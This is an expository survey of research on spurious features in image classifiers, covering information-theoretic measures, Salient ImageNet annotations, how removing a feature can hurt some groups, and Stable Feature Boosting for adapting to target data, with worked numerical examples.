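A classifier that ignores a spurious feature loses any information the feature carries about the label. *Quantifying Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Hamman and colleagues, 2024) measures part of this loss as unique information, which is information about the label that the spurious feature provides and the core feature does not. In the earlier set of 800 colored digits, shape agrees with the label in 75% of the images and color in 90%. Together they provide 0.60 bits about the label, while shape alone provides 0.19. A classifier limited to shape therefore loses 0.41 bits, of which 0.34 are unique to color and 0.07 come only from combining the two. Its accuracy is 75% instead of 90%, as long as color keeps its relation to the label.

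If the core feature determines every label, the spurious feature contains no unique information about the label. Yet on Waterbirds, Halder and colleagues measured more unique information in the backgrounds than information of any kind in the birds, probably because their method first reduces each image to a cluster, which loses much of the detail that identifies a bird. How much a classifier loses in practice therefore depends on how well the encoder represents the core feature and on whether the other feature is entirely spurious. Answer length, for example, is not entirely spurious.

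### Sorting ImageNet's latents by hand

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) asked people which features belong to an object and which only accompany it. They used a ResNet-50 trained to resist small adversarial changes to its input, because the latents of such networks tend to respond to things people can recognize. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, they took the five latents that contributed most to the class score, measured as each latent's average activation times its weight in the head.

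Five crowd workers judged each latent from the five images that activated it most, heat maps of the pixels responsible, and copies of the images altered to activate it more strongly. They decided whether the highlighted thing was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. A latent counted as spurious for a class if most of the workers chose either a separate object or the background. Of the 1,160 latents, 160 counted as spurious, including all five for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt".

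Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) extended the labels to all 1,000 classes in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, which took another 137 workers according to *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022). Of the 5,000 pairs of class and latent, 630 were spurious, spread over 357 classes. One latent that seems to respond to mountains was spurious for ibexes, skis and marmots but core for valleys and volcanoes. Deleting it from the representation would therefore help some classes and harm others, so with many classes the split between core and spurious latents has to differ from class to class.

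The workers judged whether a feature was part of the object, not whether it would keep predicting the label in other data. A flame, for example, is not part of a matchstick, but it may predict the label "matchstick" well in almost any collection of photographs.

### Noise on the object and around it

To measure how much a classifier relies on a region, Singla and Feizi add random noise there and record how far accuracy falls. If m is the heat map, with values between 0 and 1, the altered image is

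x + σ · (noise × m),

where the multiplication is pixel by pixel. With σ = 0.25, the content of the image remains recognizable. A standard ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of drakes (male ducks) correctly. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 points, while noise on a core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6.

Averaged over classes, noise on core and spurious regions reduced the accuracy of four standard networks by similar amounts, and Singla and Feizi concluded that the networks did not distinguish between the two. In the 2022 paper, Singla and colleagues found this comparison flawed because the two tests had used different images and the spurious heat maps often covered part of the object. They therefore enlarged the core regions slightly and treated everything outside them as spurious. All 42 networks they tested then lost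 more accuracy from noise on the object than from noise around it. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 92.2% to 84.5% with noise around the object and to 57.6% with noise on it. The starting accuracy is high because the test images come from ImageNet's training set.

They also scaled the gap between the two results so that 1 is the largest gap possible for a network with the same average accuracy under noise. The scaled gap averaged 0.41 for convolutional networks and 0.23 for transformers, which suggests that transformers relied more on the surroundings. But a network that is robust to noise can still use an object with noise added to it, and the scaling corrects for this only roughly.

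### When the flame identifies the matchstick

Relying on a spurious feature can help or hurt. For the 324 classes that had both core and spurious latents, Singla and colleagues compared the images the adversarially trained network correctly assigned to each class with those it wrongly assigned to it. In 84 classes, the wrongly assigned images activated the spurious latents more strongly and the core latents less strongly, so the spurious features probably caused the mistakes. For example, the network classified a fireboat as an airship, apparently because the background looked like a cloudy sky.

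In 17 classes the pattern was reversed, with core latents more active in the misclassified images and spurious latents more active in the correctly classified ones. In one photograph, most of a matchstick lay outside the frame, and the flame led the network to the right answer. Spurious features thus seem to do harm about five times as often as they correct a mistake. However, this estimate comes from comparing average activations, and the researchers did not delete the latents to see how accuracy would change.

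They trained networks to rely less on the surroundings by adding noise outside the object in randomly chosen training batches and penalizing the network if small changes there affected its loss. Accuracy with noise around the object rose from 52.0% to 63.9%. Accuracy on unaltered images went from 74.4% to 75.0%, a difference no larger than the variation between runs, but adding noise in every batch lowered it. A network can therefore rely much less on spurious features without losing measurable accuracy on unaltered images, at least when it can still use those features in some of its training images.

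### Removing one input changes the other weights

Removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy even if the core features determine the label exactly and the spurious feature adds no information. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows this for linear models with fewer training examples than parameters. Many sets of weights then fit the training data perfectly, and gradient descent tends to find the set with the smallest sum of squares. Removing an input changes which set has the smallest sum.

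In their example, the target is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃, where the z's are core features. The spurious feature is s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. The only training example has z = (1, 0, 0), so s = 1 and y = 2. Without s, the smallest weights that fit are (2, 0, 0), with a sum of squares of 4. With s, a weight of 1 on z₁ and 1 on s fits just as well, with a sum of squares of only 2. Replacing s by its formula shows what this model predicts:

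z₁ + (z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃) = 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃.

| | Weight on z₁ | Weight on z₂ | Weight on z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Model without s | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Model with s | 2 | 2 | −2 |

The model with s has the correct weight on z₂, although z₂ was zero in training. For a test case with z = (0, 1, 0), removing s raises the squared error from 0 to 4. For z = (0, 0, 1), removing it lowers the error from 16 to 4. Removing s therefore increases the error for a group whose members differ mainly in z₂ and reduces it for a group whose members differ mainly in z₃.

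The general condition depends on the directions that never varied in training. Let w be the weight the model gives to s, and let y′ and s′ be the parts of y and s that come from those unseen directions. If w is positive, the model with s has the lower error exactly when

w < 2 · average(y′s′) / average(s′²),

with both averages taken over the test data. The training data contain no information about y′, so they cannot show whether the condition holds. Balancing does not settle the matter either. Khani and Liang prove that even if s and y are unrelated in both training and test data, either model can be the better one.

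In another of their examples, which has two spurious features, removing one raises the weight on the other from 2/3 to 1. This is another way that correcting one shortcut can increase reliance on another, as happened with UrbanCars.

### Whose accuracy falls

Khani and Liang then trained small neural networks on 1,000 CelebA photographs to predict whether a person wears lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature. One network received the photograph and a separate input indicating whether the person wears earrings, and the other received only the photograph. Omitting the separate input removed the spurious feature only partially, because the earrings were still visible in the photograph.

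| Group | Share of images | With earrings input | Without it | Without it, after self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Only earrings | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Only lipstick | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| All images | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |

Average accuracy fell by only one point, but accuracy fell by 11 points in one group and rose by 26 in another. In a similar experiment with pairs of digits, the difference between the two networks shrank with larger training sets, as the theory predicts.

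The last column shows a partial remedy. The network with the earrings input labels 50,000 new photographs, and a network without that input trains on both these labels and the original ones. In the linear theory, the second network would make the same predictions as the first, including its errors on minority groups, but in practice it recovered most of the lost average accuracy and kept nearly all of the gain in the smallest group.

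Whether removal lowers accuracy also depends on how the groups are weighted. If each of the four groups counts equally, average accuracy in the table rises from 73.3% to 77.6% when the earrings input is removed. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) also finds that accuracy on a balanced test set and worst-group accuracy tended to rise together across many training mixtures. Worst-group accuracy conflicts with average accuracy on data that resemble the training set, where most images come from groups in which the shortcut works. DFR lost about four points on that average for both Waterbirds and CelebA, and Chroma-VAE lost far more on chest X-rays.

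Even worst-group accuracy can fall if a correction goes too far. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) varies how strongly it suppresses a feature in a trained network. Beyond a certain strength, worst-group accuracy fell again because a different group, which still relied on the feature, had become the worst. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) uses a training method that lies between group DRO and a version that ignores groups. On census data with a shift in education, it had the best average accuracy (71.5%) and the best worst-group accuracy (61.3%) of the methods compared.

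### Relearning the spurious feature on target data

When the relation between color and label reverses, a classifier that accounts for the reversal could still use color to predict the label. In a model from *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, the core and spurious features are normally distributed, and the spurious feature's relation to the label changes sign between two subgroups. If the core feature's class averages are 1 standard deviation from zero and the spurious feature's are 2, the core feature alone gives 84% accuracy in both subgroups. The best classifier for the subgroup with the usual sign is 99% accurate there and 9% accurate in the other, but a classifier fitted to the other subgroup would reach 99% in that subgroup.

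Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, propose a way to relearn the relation without target labels. They call a feature stable if its relation to the label is the same in every environment, and unstable otherwise, which roughly corresponds to core and spurious. Their method, Stable Feature Boosting (SFB), uses labeled data from several environments to train a classifier on stable features and to separate out the unstable ones. It then adapts to the target data:

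1. For each unlabeled target image, use the stable classifier's probability as a provisional label.
2. Estimate how often these labels are right in each class, ε₀ and ε₁, from the stable classifier's own probabilities.
3. Fit a new classifier that predicts the provisional labels from the unstable features u. Call its output q(u).
4. Correct for the errors in the provisional labels: P(y = 1 | u) = (q(u) + ε₀ − 1) / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1).
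5. Add the log-odds from the stable and unstable features and subtract the log-odds of the label itself, so that the base rate does not count twice.

Suppose shape is right 75% of the time and color, which was right 90% of the time in training, is now right only 10% of the time. Each provisional label is 0.75 or 0.25, and both accuracies are 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. For a color that used to indicate label 1, the new classifier outputs 0.40. The correction gives (0.40 − 0.375) / 0.25 = 0.10, which is the true probability of label 1. If an example has this color and its shape indicates label 1, the log-odds are 1.1 from shape and −2.2 from color, so the combined prediction is label 0. Accuracy rises from 75% to 90%, even though the provisional labels came only from shape, the weaker feature.

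This works only if the stable and unstable features are independent given the label, because the errors in the provisional labels are then unrelated to the unstable features and can be corrected. If a bird classifier often mistook ducks for landbirds, and the ducks in the target images were usually on land, its mistakes would be concentrated on land backgrounds. SFB would then overestimate how strongly a land background indicates a landbird.

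Eastwood and colleagues give an extreme case, in which the stable and unstable features are independent coin flips. In one environment, the label is 1 exactly when both features are 1. In another, it is 1 exactly when the stable feature is 1 and the unstable one is 0. The unlabeled data and the stable classifier are identical in both environments, so no method could learn from them how to use the unstable feature.

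The stable classifier must also be better than chance and well calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match how often it is right. If it is only slightly better than chance, SFB can still learn the correct relation but needs more unlabeled data.

| Accuracy on target data | Standard training | SFB, stable features only | SFB after adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, features independent given the label | 9.9% | 74.7% | 89.2% |
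| Artificial data, features dependent | 11.6% | 74.9% | 88.6% |
| Colored digits | 27.9% | 70.6% | 88.1% |
| PACS, photographs | 93.0% | 93.7% | 95.8% |
| PACS, art | 79.3% | 78.1% | 80.4% |
| PACS, cartoons | 74.3% | 73.7% | 76.6% |
| PACS, sketches | 65.4% | 69.7% | 71.8% |

On the colored digits, SFB came close to the 89.9% accuracy of a network trained on labeled target images. Using a standard-trained network's own predictions as provisional labels left its accuracy on the first artificial dataset at 9.9%, so the gain depends on starting from a stable classifier. SFB also did well on the artificial data that violate the independence condition, possibly because the violation was weak in the target environment. The gains on PACS were only two to three points, and on tumor slides from a new hospital all the methods performed similarly once properly tuned. *Unifying Invariant and Variant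 Features for Graph Out-of-Distribution* (2024) applies nearly the same steps to graphs, which are sets of linked items.

### Discarding or adapting

The choice depends on how the relation might change. With the colored digits, a classifier fitted to the training data always follows color. The accuracies under different target relations, assuming enough unlabeled data to adapt perfectly, are as follows:

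| Color agrees with label in target data | Keep the training rule | Shape only | Adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 75% | 90% |
| 60% | 60% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 10% | 75% | 90% |

Without target data, the choice is between the first two columns. If the relation between color and label will either stay the same or reverse completely, keeping the training rule gives higher expected accuracy only when the chance of a reversal is below about 19%. Even below that threshold, discarding color is the safer choice for anyone who cannot risk 10% accuracy.

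Spurious correlations may rarely reverse in ordinary data. *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) compared models on 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health and employment. In every task, a model using all available features was more accurate in new domains than one limited to features that cause the outcome. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found that methods designed to transfer across hospitals clearly beat standard training only when the researchers added an extreme spurious correlation and reversed it in the test data.

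Two papers from 2025 argue that such results partly reflect the choice of test data. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) finds that many popular benchmarks contain no harmful change in a spurious correlation, so standard training does well on them. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identifies coherent subsets of images within common benchmarks on which higher accuracy on the training distribution no longer went with higher accuracy on the new data, so average accuracy on a new domain can be high while accuracy on part of it is low. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can make accuracy on the new data fall as accuracy on the training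 distribution rises.

Adapting is better when there are many unlabeled target images, the stable classifier is reliable, and there is good reason to think its errors are unrelated to the spurious feature. A clinic diagnosing its first patient has no such collection of images. If a clinic pools scans from two machines, and the spurious feature is related to the diagnosis in opposite ways on each, it would learn a mixture that suits neither machine.

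Adapting also optimizes average accuracy on the target data, and it can leave worst-group accuracy as low as standard training does. In the example where color is right 10% of the time, the adapted classifier always predicts the opposite of what color used to indicate. It misclassifies every image in the 10% where the old relation still holds, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%. The classifier that uses only shape is 75% accurate in every group.
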